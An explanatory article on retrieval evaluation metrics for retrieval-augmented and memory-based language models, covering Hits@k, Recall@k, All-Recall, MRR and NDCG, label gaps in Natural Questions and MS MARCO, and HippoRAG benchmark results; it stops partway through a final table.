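# Recall@k and Other Retrieval Metrics for Memory and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models

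## The metrics and what they count

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from text fetched for the question as well as from what it learned in training. A memory system applies the same idea to a model's past interactions, such as earlier conversations with a user, by storing them and retrieving parts of them later. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical RAG pipeline. The software cuts long documents into short chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. When a question comes in, the software turns it into a vector and looks for the chunks whose vectors are closest. A slower model may then reorder these candidates. The best few, perhaps three to five, go to the reader, the language model that writes the answer.

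Memory systems follow the same steps. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026), which compares memory strategies for conversational agents, describes them as store, retrieve and generate. The system updates its memory after each turn of a conversation, retrieves context from that memory when a new question arrives, and has the model answer from the question and the context. *LongMemEval*, a benchmark for chat assistants with long histories, divides the process in nearly the same way, into indexing, retrieval and reading.

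A system can give a wrong answer because its search missed the right text or because its reader misused it. Retrieval metrics score only the search. They compare the top k items of a ranked list, where k is the cutoff, with a set of items marked in advance as right. Each item, called a retrieval unit, may be a dialogue turn, a passage, a whole session or a document. The candidate pool is all the units the system can choose from for a question. A given score means more when the pool is large, since five random picks from ten units will often include the right one.

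### What counts as right

The items marked as correct for a question are its gold items, and together they make up its gold set. Benchmarks usually label them in one of three ways, which can be illustrated with the question "Which country did the architect of the Sydney Opera House come from?", whose answer is Denmark.

The loosest label is the answer string. Any retrieved passage containing "Denmark" then counts, even one about pig farming. The survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), which covers questions that need facts from more than one place, lists this measure as "answer recall". It also lists "paragraph recall", which uses evidence passages. In this example, one passage names Jørn Utzon as the architect and another gives his nationality. The third kind of label is a source document or, in a chat history, a session. If the gold documents are the encyclopaedia articles on the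 Opera House and on Utzon, a chunk from the wrong paragraph of either article could still count.

The labels a benchmark scores against can be coarser than its description suggests. Cherif describes Recall@k in terms of a "reference turn", but the evaluation matches retrieved memories against gold sessions. *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that answers questions about a traffic-sign manual, counts a chunk as relevant if its page, its section, or a table or figure reference matches the marked evidence. In *MemCog* (2026), a paper on memory for conversational agents, a language model judges whether a retrieved memory has the same content as a gold one, so the score depends on that judge as well as on the search.

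Outside a benchmark there is usually no gold set. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) point out in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* that nobody knows how many documents in a large, changing collection are relevant to a query, so nobody can compute recall. Within a benchmark, recall counts only the passages that annotators marked, so retrieving a passage that answers the question but that they overlooked does not raise recall.

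### The formulas

For one question, let g be the number of gold items, h the number of those that appear in the top k, and r the rank of the first gold item in the list.

- Hits@k = 1 if h ≥ 1, otherwise 0
- Recall@k = h / g
- All-Recall@k = 1 if h = g, otherwise 0
- Precision@k = h / k
- Reciprocal rank = 1 / r
- NDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

A benchmark's score is normally the unweighted average of its per-question scores. Hits@k then becomes the share of questions with at least one gold item in the top k, and the average reciprocal rank is called mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If a system returns only k items and none is gold, the reciprocal rank is 0.

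Hits, Recall, All-Recall and Precision depend only on which items are in the top k, not on their order. When there are more than k gold items, Recall@k cannot reach 100%. *PERSIST* (2026), a paper on memory for spoken dialogue, notes that Recall@1 cannot exceed 50% when there are two gold items.

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures both how many gold items appear in the top k and how high they rank. DCG@k is the sum of 1 / log₂(i + 1) over the gold items in the top k, where i is the item's rank. An item at rank 1 contributes 1, at rank 2 about 0.63, at rank 3 exactly 0.5, and at rank 5 about 0.39. IDCG@k, the "ideal" value, is the same sum for a perfect ranking, with all the gold items at the top. NDCG@k is DCG@k divided by IDCG@k, so it lies between 0 and 1. Some papers, including *UniFAR* (2026) on scientific document search, write the numerator as 2 to the power of an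 item's relevance grade, minus 1. With yes-or-no labels this is 1 or 0, so the two versions differ only when relevance has several grades.

### One question, two systems

Suppose a question has three gold items. System A ranks them 1st, 12th and 15th, and system B ranks them 3rd, 4th and 5th. The scores at a cutoff of 5 are as follows.

| Metric | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits@5 | 1 | 1 |
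| Recall@5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| All-Recall@5 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision@5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 1/3 |
| NDCG@5 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The systems tie on Hits@5. A's reciprocal rank is three times B's, because nothing after the first gold item affects that score. B scores higher on every other measure. For NDCG, the ideal sum is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. A's sum is 1, from its single item at the top, and B's is 0.5 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 1.32.

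Which metric is useful depends on the question. If any one of the three items would answer it, both systems have retrieved enough. If the answer requires all three, system A has missed two.

The cutoff can also change which system scores higher. At k = 15 both systems have retrieved all three relevant items, so Hits, Recall and All-Recall are all 1 and Precision is 3/15 for each. But A now overtakes B on NDCG. A's two late items raise its score to 0.71, while B stays at 0.62 because it had already retrieved all three.

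A small change in the definition can do the same at k = 5. Azad and colleagues compute the ideal DCG from only the relevant chunks the system retrieved, not from the whole gold set. System A retrieved one relevant chunk and ranked it first, so it scores 1.0, while B stays at 0.62. Relevant chunks that a system misses don't lower its score. This version of NDCG measures how well a system ordered what it found, and a reader who took it for the usual one would draw the opposite conclusion about A and B.

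### How Hits, Recall and All-Recall relate

The fraction h / g always lies between 0 and 1. All-Recall@k is that fraction rounded down to a whole number, and Hits@k is the fraction rounded up. So on every question, and therefore on the average too,

All-Recall@k ≤ Recall@k ≤ Hits@k.

When there is only one gold item, the fraction is already 0 or 1, so rounding doesn't change it and the three scores are equal. Precision@k is then Hits@k divided by k.

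*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong et al., 2026) reports results that show both situations on its benchmark, whose questions need text and images. One tested system, the text-to-image version of mKG-RAG, searches only images. On questions that end with a look at one target image, it had a Recall@5 of 45.3%, a Hits@5 of 45.4% and a Precision@5 of 9.1%, about a fifth of the other two, as expected with one gold image per question. On questions that need a visual clue at the start and another at the end, its Hits@5 was 55.5% but its Recall@5 was only 32.8%.

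The gap between Hits@5 and Recall@5 was wider for M²RAG, which searches text and images together. It scored 71.0% on Hits@5 and 32.2% on Recall@5 over the whole benchmark, and 85.9% and 27.8% on questions that require comparing a set of images. These scores can be compared within a system but not safely between the two systems, because Cai and colleagues varied the gold set with the retriever, from images alone to images and articles together.

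The three scores can differ widely for the same search. Suppose a search finds each gold item with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With three gold items, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, the expected fraction found is 0.8, and the chance of finding all three is 0.8³ = 0.512. With five, the chance of finding at least one rises to 0.9997 and the chance of finding all of them falls to 0.33, while expected Recall stays at 0.8.

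Real searches don't find each item independently. If a search finds either all three items or none on each question, all three scores are 0.8. If it never misses more than one, a Recall of 0.8 means that it finds everything on 40% of the questions and misses one item on the other 60%. So with three gold items, a Recall of 0.8 can go with an All-Recall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and neither can be calculated from the other without the results for each question. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (Song and Lee, 2026) makes the same observation about questions that need several passages: a retriever can have high recall and still miss one necessary passage on many of them.

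### One name, several quantities

Papers do not use the names of these metrics consistently. Oche and colleagues define Recall@k as the proportion of queries for which a relevant document appears in the top k, which is Hits@k. Cherif gives the fraction formula, h / g, under the same name, but introduces it as whether the gold turn is among the top k, which describes a hit. For system A above, Oche and colleagues' definition gives a Recall@5 of 1, while Cherif's formula gives 0.33.

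The two definitions give the same value when each question has only one gold item. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025), a tool for testing RAG systems on specialised documents, generates each test question from one chunk of text, and the paper gives Hit Rate@K as another name for its Recall@K. The difference matters in the paper by Azad and colleagues, which reports a Recall@5 of 86.7% to 88.0%. Its appendix defines this as a question-level hit, but defines "visual-crop recall", for retrieved figures and tables, as a fraction.

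The term "hit" is also ambiguous. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses the common meaning, that at least one relevant document is in the top K. In *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), a hit requires the full gold evidence set, which is All-Recall@k. The confusion predates RAG. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) traced a hit rate above 1, which is impossible under the usual definition, to code that computed the average number of correct items per user. At a cutoff of 20, that value was exactly 20 times the precision. The paper behind the code described a different quantity, and the reference it cited for the formal definition defined a third, recall.

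All-Recall@k is also called "Perfect Recall" in Song and Lee, EM@k (for exact match) in *PERSIST*, and acc@k in the survey *Multi-hop Question Answering*.

Where the evidence has more structure, even a correct reading of "any" and "all" is not enough. In *CloneMem* (2026), a memory benchmark built on people's digital traces, a question may rest on several facts, each with its own set of supporting photos or chat logs. The benchmark has five scores under the heading of Recall@K. Suppose a question needs two facts, one supported by two chat logs and the other by one photo, and the system finds one of the logs and the photo. It scores:

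- 2/3 on the "Flat" version, the plain fraction of items found
- 0 on "All-All", which requires every item for every fact
- 1 on "All-Any", which requires at least one item for every fact
- 1 on "Any-All", which requires every item for at least one fact
- 1 on "Any-Any", which requires a single item for any fact

Finally, recall scores with the same name can differ in how they combine results across questions. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents remember their work with a user, reports one set of recall scores averaged over questions and another, Recall@All, that pools the gold items of all questions before dividing. Suppose one question has a single gold item, which the system finds, and another has five, of which it finds one. The average over questions is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. The pooled score is 2/6, or 0.33, because the question with five gold items now has five times the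 weight of the other.

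## One right answer: Natural Questions and MS MARCO

When a question has one gold item, Hits, Recall and All-Recall are equal, but even simple factual questions can be hard to score. On Natural Questions, a widely used benchmark, researchers usually check whether a retrieved passage contains the answer. On MS MARCO, another widely used benchmark, they check how high a system ranks a passage that an annotator picked. With either method, researchers sometimes score a passage incorrectly.

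### Looking for the answer string

Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used it to test their Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) against BM25, the standard keyword search method. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words, and does poorly when a relevant passage uses different words. Their example is "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about "the villain Sauron" answers without the words "bad guy". DPR uses two BERT language models, one for questions and one for passages, to turn each text into a vector of 768 numbers. Training on pairs of questions and passages moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together.

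The test had four steps.

1. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each and put the article's title in front of every passage.
2. For each of 3,610 test questions, the system retrieved the k passages it ranked highest, with k set to 20 or 100.
3. A question counted as a success if at least one of those passages contained the answer.
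4. The score, top-k accuracy, was the share of questions that succeeded.

This is Hits@k with the answer string as the label. Other papers use other names for it. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021), for example, calls it "recall-at-K". The caption to the DPR results describes the score as the percentage of retrieved passages that contain the answer, which would be Precision@k. The definition in the paper's text is the right one. The scores rise between k = 20 and k = 100, whereas precision normally falls as the list gets longer.

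| Passages retrieved | BM25 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.1% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 73.7% | 85.4% |

These figures are out of date, and the BM25 ones were too low even when they were published. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) closely reproduced the DPR results, but its BM25 results were higher by nearly seven points at k = 20 and nearly five at k = 100, averaged over the datasets. For Natural Questions, the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports 62.9% for BM25 at k = 20 and 78.3% at k = 100. With these BM25 scores, DPR's lead in the figures above falls from 19 points to about 16 at k = 20, and from 12 to 7 at k = 100.

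DPR also lost to BM25 on one of the five datasets in the original paper, SQuAD, where it reached 63.2% at k = 20 and BM25 reached 68.8%. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this partly to SQuAD's annotators, who wrote each question with the passage in front of them and so reused its words. Either system can therefore score higher on the same metric and the same Wikipedia passages, depending on where the questions came from.

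### False credit and missed credit

Looking for the answer string made sense in 2020 because the readers of the time were extractive, meaning they copied the answer out of a retrieved passage. The string was never sufficient for a correct answer, and it is no longer strictly necessary, because a current language model can answer from a paraphrase or from what it learned in training.

Another of Karpukhin and colleagues' sample questions is "Who first voiced Meg on Family Guy?" The answer is Lacey Chabert. A passage listing the cast of the film *Mean Girls* contains her name, so it gets full credit even though it doesn't mention Meg (false credit). A passage that reads "Chabert voiced Meg in the first season" answers the question but gets no credit, because it doesn't contain the full name "Lacey Chabert" (missed credit).

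False credit is more likely when k is large and when the answer is short, such as a year or a small number. For example, "1917" might appear by chance somewhere in the 10,000 words of a hundred 100-word passages. It is less clear how much harm false credit does. Karpukhin and colleagues found that training DPR on annotated passages was only slightly better than training it on highly ranked passages that merely contained the answer. But BM25 retrieved those passages, so they also shared words with the question, which makes a chance match less likely.

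*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) offers similar reassurance. In one test condition, it gave readers a supposedly correct passage, found by searching for the answer string. Dropping the 15% of passages that scored lowest changed the readers' results by at most one point. The study also searched a pool of 500,000 passages for the answers to 1,000 questions and found a match for only 756 questions, so no retriever could have scored above 75.6% on that pool.

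Missed credit can be much larger. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested page retrieval on long visual documents. Even after ignoring differences in capital letters, spacing and thousands separators, it found that for 96 of its 208 questions, the answer string appeared on none of the pages that held the evidence, so a perfect search would have scored zero on those questions. Such documents are hard for string matching, and the share should be lower for Wikipedia text, where annotators took the answers from the articles.

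Language models also word their answers in many different ways. *CLEV* (2025) compared exact matching of final answers with other ways of judging them, and found that exact matching wrongly rejected 17.0% to 34.7% of answers and wrongly accepted at most 0.7%. Those rates don't carry over to passages, because a passage only has to contain the reference answer, not match it exactly. This makes checking passages more lenient and more likely to give false credit.

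Researchers still report the share of questions whose answer appears in the top k passages. *ASRank* (2025), a method for reordering search results, uses this measure, and *Rankify* (2025), a software toolkit, publishes it for many retrievers. In *Rankify*'s results, DPR's first passage contains the answer for 48.67% of the questions in Natural Questions.

### MS MARCO and its single labelled passage

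MS MARCO avoids false credit from chance matches by labelling passages instead of strings. Its queries come from Bing's search logs, and its pool holds 8.8 million passages from web pages. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) describes the labelling. For each query, Bing retrieved its top documents, and software extracted ten candidate passages from them. An assessor saw the ten together and picked one that contained an answer, or occasionally more than one. The assessor was not asked to find every passage with an answer, or the best one, and nobody looked at the rest of the pool.

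The development set, which researchers can use to test their own systems, has 6,980 queries. Of these, 6,590 (94%) have one labelled passage, and none has more than four. The official score is MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank with a cutoff of 10.

MRR is much older than MS MARCO. In 1999, it was the score for the first question-answering track at TREC, the evaluation conference run by the US standards institute NIST (Voorhees, 2000, *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Report*). Systems had to answer 200 short factual questions, each with a ranked list of up to five responses (TREC slide, *Question Answering Track*). A response was a text string of at most 50 or 250 bytes, with the document it came from. Another TREC slide, *Reciprocal Rank*, lists the score's strengths and weaknesses. It "averages well" and copes with questions for which a system finds no answer. But it can take only six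 values per question (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 0), and it gives a system no credit for finding several correct answers or for recognising that it doesn't know.

At TREC, the score depended on the rank of the first correct response, whichever it was, but on MS MARCO it depends on the rank of a passage that an assessor happened to pick.

Suppose a system returns the following list for the question about Meg, and the assessor had picked the passage that is now fourth.

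| Rank | Passage | Contains "Lacey Chabert" | Answers the question | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cast list of *Mean Girls* | yes | no | no |
| 2 | "Chabert voiced Meg in the first season" | no | yes | no |
| 3 | Article on Meg that names Lacey Chabert as her first voice | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | Article on *Family Guy* with the same fact | yes | yes | yes |

The reciprocal rank is 1 when scored by answer string and 1/4 when scored by labelled passage. Someone reading down the list would find the answer in second place, for a reciprocal rank of 1/2. At a cutoff of 3, the search counts as a success by answer string but a failure by labelled passage.

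### Better than perfect

Arabzadeh and colleagues noticed that the passages their own ranker put first often looked as good as the labelled ones, or better. Qu and colleagues, whose RocketQA was then the leading system on MS MARCO, had also examined highly ranked passages without labels and judged 70% of them relevant.

To test the observation, Arabzadeh and colleagues ran a ranker on all 6,980 development queries. The ranker combined keyword search with two BERT-based reordering steps and stood 30th on the leaderboard in early 2021. For each query, crowd workers saw two passages side by side, in random order, and chose the one that "best answers the question". Each batch of ten comparisons also contained three test pairs that set a labelled passage against an obviously irrelevant one, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed a test pair.

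On 1,868 queries, the ranker had put the labelled passage first. The workers compared it with the ranker's second choice and preferred the labelled passage 65.7% of the time. This was a check on the workers, since they should prefer the top passage. If the labelled passage was the best in each case, the workers were wrong about a third of the time.

On the other 5,112 queries, the ranker had put a different passage first. The workers compared that passage with the labelled one and preferred the ranker's choice on 2,996 queries (58.6%). A ranker that always put the labelled passage first would have a perfect MRR of 1. Arabzadeh and colleagues called the real ranker "better than perfect" because people would prefer its first result on 43% of all queries and the perfect ranker's on 30%. Both rankers would put the same passage first on the remaining 27%.

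A query with the labelled passage in second place or lower scores at most 1/2, so each of the 2,996 queries lost at least half a point for a result that the workers preferred. Averaged over all 6,980 queries, this lowered MRR by at least 0.21. The ranker's official MRR@10 on the set was 0.39.

Some of the preferences reflect ambiguity in the query rather than the quality of the passages. For the query "what is ladder move", the labelled passage is about climbing the career ladder, and the ranker's is about an instruction in ladder logic, a programming language for industrial controllers. The searcher could have wanted either. For "what are the steps to a waltz dance", the labelled passage is plainly worse, because it refers to a missing diagram and covers only the leader's steps.

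In a second experiment, Arabzadeh and colleagues tested whether the labels affect the order of systems on the leaderboard. For each of 500 randomly chosen queries, they pooled the labelled passage with the top passages from the best runs they could obtain. This method, called shallow pooling, gave about six passages per query. Workers compared every pair, and the passage that won most often became the new label. The original labelled passages won 46.6% of their comparisons.

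Under the new labels, a ranking that was perfect under the old ones had an MRR@10 of only 0.332, while the ten best runs scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The run that had placed first among those studied fell behind the next two, and the run that had placed third got the best new score. Across all 16 runs, the old and new scores still agreed broadly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.65, so the old labels could separate strong systems from weak ones but were unreliable among the strongest. The new labels are also biased, because they can come only from passages that the pooled runs ranked first. Arabzadeh and colleagues checked the effect of this on one run that had gained under the new labels. It still gained when they left out the passages it had contributed.

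They propose fixing this by updating the labels. Whenever a system ranks an unjudged passage first, someone compares it with the best answer known so far, and the better of the two becomes the label.

### Can reciprocal ranks be averaged?

Some researchers think nobody should compute MRR, even with perfect labels. *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) puts it first on its list of mistakes. In an example with three queries, system A ranks the first relevant document 1st, 2nd and 4th, and system B ranks it 2nd every time.

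| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Mean rank | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58 | 0.50 |

B finds the document sooner on average, but A has the higher MRR. Fuhr objected that the steps of the reciprocal rank are unequal. Falling from 1st place to 2nd lowers the score by 0.5, as much as falling from 2nd place to not being found at all. He argued that an average makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal differences in the score mean equal differences in the thing measured. In his view, reciprocal ranks give only an order, so one may take their median but not their mean. He recommended the mean rank of the first relevant document instead. But if a system finds no relevant document, there is no rank to average, whereas MRR gives that case a score of 0, which TREC's slide had listed among its strengths.

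Tetsuya Sakai replied in 2020 that averaging reciprocal ranks is legitimate and that Fuhr's rules were not absolute truths. Moffat (2022) made a fuller argument in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, saying that a metric assigns each ranked list a number for how useful it is to a searcher, and that these numbers can be averaged like any others. Reciprocal rank is the right choice if a good result in first place is worth twice as much to the searcher as one in second place and three times as much as one in third.

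He illustrated this with salaries, an example he developed in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (Moffat, 2023). A university pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. Unlike the job titles, the salaries can be averaged, even though they are unevenly spaced. In the same way, eight searches with reciprocal ranks of 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1 have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5.

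Fuhr and his co-authors Marco Ferrante and Nicola Ferro did not accept the comparison. Moffat quotes them as replying that the salaries are not on an interval scale either, so "means cannot be computed". Their *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) defends their own solution, "intervalization", which replaces the possible scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. Reciprocal rank with a cutoff of k has k + 1 possible scores, so after intervalization a first relevant document at rank r receives (k + 1 − r) / k, and a miss receives 0. With a cutoff of 10, system A gets (1 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.87 and system B gets 0.9, so B wins, as it did on mean rank.

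Moffat replies that spacing the scores evenly creates a different metric for a different searcher. Each place down the list then lowers the score by the same amount, and finding nothing is only as bad as finding the document in 11th place. That may describe someone reading patiently through a list, but it hardly describes someone who wants one quick answer.

Moffat has the stronger argument on arithmetic, since unequal steps don't make a mean of usefulness scores meaningless. Fuhr's example still matters for reading leaderboards, because it shows that the winner can depend on a judgement about searchers that few papers defend. Moffat reports that in November 2022 the European Conference on Information Retrieval asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that warned against averaging reciprocal ranks. Researchers who want to avoid the dispute can report Hits@1 and Hits@10 alongside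 MRR. A hit is either 0 or 1, so the spacing problem doesn't arise.

### A searcher who stops and a reader who doesn't

Reciprocal rank models a user who reads down a list and stops at the first relevant result. Each result before that one lowers the score, and results after it have no effect. Diaz (2023), in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, describes the metric as suited to users who want exactly one relevant item, but poor at telling good systems apart. Two systems that usually put a relevant item first will tie on most queries.

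A language model in a RAG system, by contrast, receives all k passages at once, so their order makes no difference if the model uses them equally well. Suppose two retrievers each supply five passages. The first puts the gold passage at rank 1 on half the questions and misses it on the rest, while the second puts it at rank 5 on every question. The first has the higher MRR, 0.5 versus 0.2, but the second is more useful to the model because it always supplies the evidence. Hits@5 reflects this, at 50% for the first and 100% for the second.

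For its own test set, *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a report on adapting language models to modern Greek, likewise recommends MRR when the reader uses only the top document. It treats Recall@k as the most important retrieval score because the reader can't use a passage it never receives. MRR is also useful for a system that passes on only one or two passages, and for a first search whose results go to a reordering model that can process only a few passages.

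### Missing labels since 2025

Work from the past two years has confirmed the problem that Arabzadeh and colleagues described, and shown that it affects training as well as MS MARCO's leaderboard. A retriever trained on the labels learns to push unlabelled passages away from the question, including those that answer it. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used language models to find such passages in MS MARCO's training set. In some cases the labelled passage was wrong. For a query about when professional ice hockey's governing organisation was established, the labelled passage gives 1997, and an unlabelled one gives the correct year, 1917. In many other cases the query was so vague that several passages answered it, as with a request to define yin and yang.

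*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) found that missing labels lower some systems' scores more than others'. It examined cases in conversational RAG where none of the top five passages was labeled relevant. A language model judged whether those passages were enough to answer the question. They were sufficient in 28% of these cases with BM25 and 72% with a hybrid retriever, which combines keyword and vector search.

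Rates like these can distort a comparison between retrievers. Suppose BM25 retrieves no labelled passage for 50% of questions and the hybrid retrieves none for 40%. Measured by the labels, the hybrid leads by 10 points. After correction for false misses, BM25 fails on 36% of questions and the hybrid on about 11%, a lead of about 25 points. If enough of the better retriever's apparent misses are false, it can even score below the weaker one.

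*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* checked whether the judging model was too lenient and accepted passages that were merely on topic. The judge had rejected 59 of 858 sets of passages that did contain a labelled one, so it was not accepting everything. Correcting for its leniency changed the rates only slightly, to 25% and 70%. A small reader model also answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly from the passages in the false misses.

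However, language models are an imperfect substitute for human annotators. *ARHN* (2026), which relabels training passages with open models, had two people check 500 pairs of queries and supposedly irrelevant passages. Agreement between the models and the people, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.31 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest. The pairs were difficult ones, chosen so that every query had at least one passage the model had relabelled, and agreement on ordinary passages may be higher. But with a κ of 0.37, a single model's label is weak evidence of whether a disputed passage is relevant.

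Repetition in the documents makes the problem worse. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) tested 1,000 questions about patients' records, each with one source note. Clinical notes often repeat each other, so a retriever can miss the source and still return the same fact from another note. The paper uses final-answer correctness as its main measure because missing the source doesn't prove the retrieved passages irrelevant. Benchmark makers can also list equivalent passages in the gold set.

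Both flaws remain, and both scores are still in use. On a benchmark with one label per question, a clear lead for the stronger retriever is probably real and may be understated, while a tie or a narrow loss could be due to the labels. The most direct way to find out is to have a person read a sample of the apparent misses.

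## Questions that need several passages: HippoRAG and RedQA

The answer to a multi-hop question depends on facts from more than one passage. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "In which district was Alhandra born?" The passage about Alhandra gives his birthplace, the town of Vila de Xira, and the passage about Vila de Xira gives the district but doesn't mention Alhandra.

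An ordinary search compares each passage with the question separately. It easily finds the passage about Alhandra, because the question names him, but little connects the question with Vila de Xira. ColBERTv2, the strongest ordinary retriever in the HippoRAG tests, returned the passage about Alhandra followed by two unrelated ones. With two gold passages, that list scores 1 on Hits@3, 1/2 on Recall@3 and 0 on All-Recall@3. Only the All-Recall score shows that the reader can't answer from these passages unless it already knows the district.

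Filters that check retrieved passages one at a time have the same problem. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tested filters that check whether a single passage implies the answer, which a passage with only half of the evidence usually doesn't. Even when the filter was given the correct answer, its score for separating gold passages from distractors never exceeded 0.669, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plain vector similarity to the question scored 0.76 to 0.89.

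### How HippoRAG finds the second passage

HippoRAG is a long-term memory for language models. Users can add passages to it without retraining the model. Its name refers to a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus holds an index of links between memories stored elsewhere in the brain. HippoRAG's index is a graph.

1. A language model reads each passage and extracts facts as triples, such as (Alhandra, born in, Vila de Xira). The names and noun phrases become nodes, and the relations become links between them.
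2. The system adds a link between any two phrases with very similar vectors, so that variants of a name are connected.
3. When a question comes in, the language model picks out the names in it, here "Alhandra", and the system finds the closest matching nodes.
4. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank follows links at random from those nodes, often jumping back to the start. Nodes that it visits often get high scores.
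5. Each passage receives the scores of the phrases it contains, and the system ranks the passages by their totals.

The node for Vila de Xira scores highly because it is one link away from Alhandra, and this raises the passage about the town in the ranking. HippoRAG ranked the two gold passages first and second.

IRCoT, an earlier method, also found both passages by searching repeatedly. After each search, a language model writes a step of reasoning, which becomes the next query. IRCoT's retrieval costs 10 to 30 times as much as HippoRAG's and takes 6 to 13 times as long.

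### Recall and All-Recall on three benchmarks

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on three sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia: MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and HotpotQA. For each set, they took 1,000 questions and pooled the gold and distractor passages that came with them. The pools held 11,656, 6,119 and 9,221 passages respectively, compared with 21 million in the DPR tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how well HippoRAG would search all of Wikipedia. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), a study of why models miss evidence, used the same pools and sample size.

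The table compares HippoRAG with ColBERTv2. HippoRAG also used ColBERTv2 here, to match names, so the difference comes from the graph.

| Benchmark | System | Recall@2 | All-Recall@2 | Recall@5 | All-Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | ColBERTv2 | 37.9% | 6.8% | 49.2% | 16.1% |
| | HippoRAG | 40.9% | 10.2% | 51.9% | 22.4% |
| 2Wiki | ColBERTv2 | 59.2% | 25.1% | 68.2% | 37.1% |
| | HippoRAG | 70.7% | 45.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |
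| HotpotQA | ColBERTv2 | 64.7% | 33.3% | 79.3% | 59.0% |
| | HippoRAG | 60.5% | 33.8% | 77.7% | 57.9% |

At k = 5, HippoRAG leads ColBERTv2 on 2Wiki by 21 points on Recall and 39 on All-Recall, and on MuSiQue by 3 points on Recall and 6 on All-Recall. On HotpotQA, ColBERTv2 leads at k = 5 by 1.6 points on Recall and 1.1 on All-Recall, while at k = 2 it leads by 4.2 points on Recall but trails HippoRAG by half a point on All-Recall.

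Some arithmetic explains these shifts. If a question has two gold passages and a search finds one, the question adds 1 to Hits, 1/2 to Recall and 0 to All-Recall. If the search finds both, it adds 1 to each. Averaged over questions with two gold passages, therefore,

All-Recall@k = 2 × Recall@k − Hits@k.

If two systems almost always find at least one passage, their Hits scores are nearly equal and the gap in All-Recall is about twice the gap in Recall. The 2Wiki figures come close to this pattern, which supports Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' conclusion that HippoRAG's gains come mostly from finding all the evidence for a question, not from finding part of it on more questions.

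HotpotQA has exactly two gold passages per question, so the formula also gives the Hits scores missing from the table. At k = 2, ColBERTv2 found at least one gold passage for 96.1% of questions and HippoRAG for 87.2%. ColBERTv2's lead on Recall therefore came from questions on which it found only one of the two passages.

Some MuSiQue questions need three or four passages, so they score 0 on All-Recall@2 whatever the system does.

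Answer quality changed in the same direction as the retrieval scores at k = 5. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured it by F1, here the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer. Replacing ColBERTv2 with HippoRAG raised F1 from 43.3 to 59.5 on 2Wiki and from 26.4 to 29.8 on MuSiQue, but lowered it from 57.7 to 55.0 on HotpotQA. The gain on 2Wiki may be partly because its questions centre on named entities, which suit a graph of names.

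With ColBERTv2 as its search engine, IRCoT, which searches repeatedly, had a higher Recall@5 than HippoRAG on MuSiQue (53.7% vs. 51.9%) and HotpotQA (82.0% vs. 77.7%), but a much lower one on 2Wiki (74.4% vs. 89.1%). Using HippoRAG as IRCoT's search engine gave the best Recall@5 on all three datasets, with 57.6% on MuSiQue, 83.0% on HotpotQA and 93.9% on 2Wiki.

### HippoRAG 2

HippoRAG lost its lead on MuSiQue once better embedding models, which turn text into vectors, became available. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared the Recall@5 of the original HippoRAG, a new version called HippoRAG 2, and NV-Embed-v2, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters. Both versions of HippoRAG used NV-Embed-v2 for matching.

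| System | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 alone | 69.7% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| HippoRAG | 53.2% | 90.4% | 77.3% |
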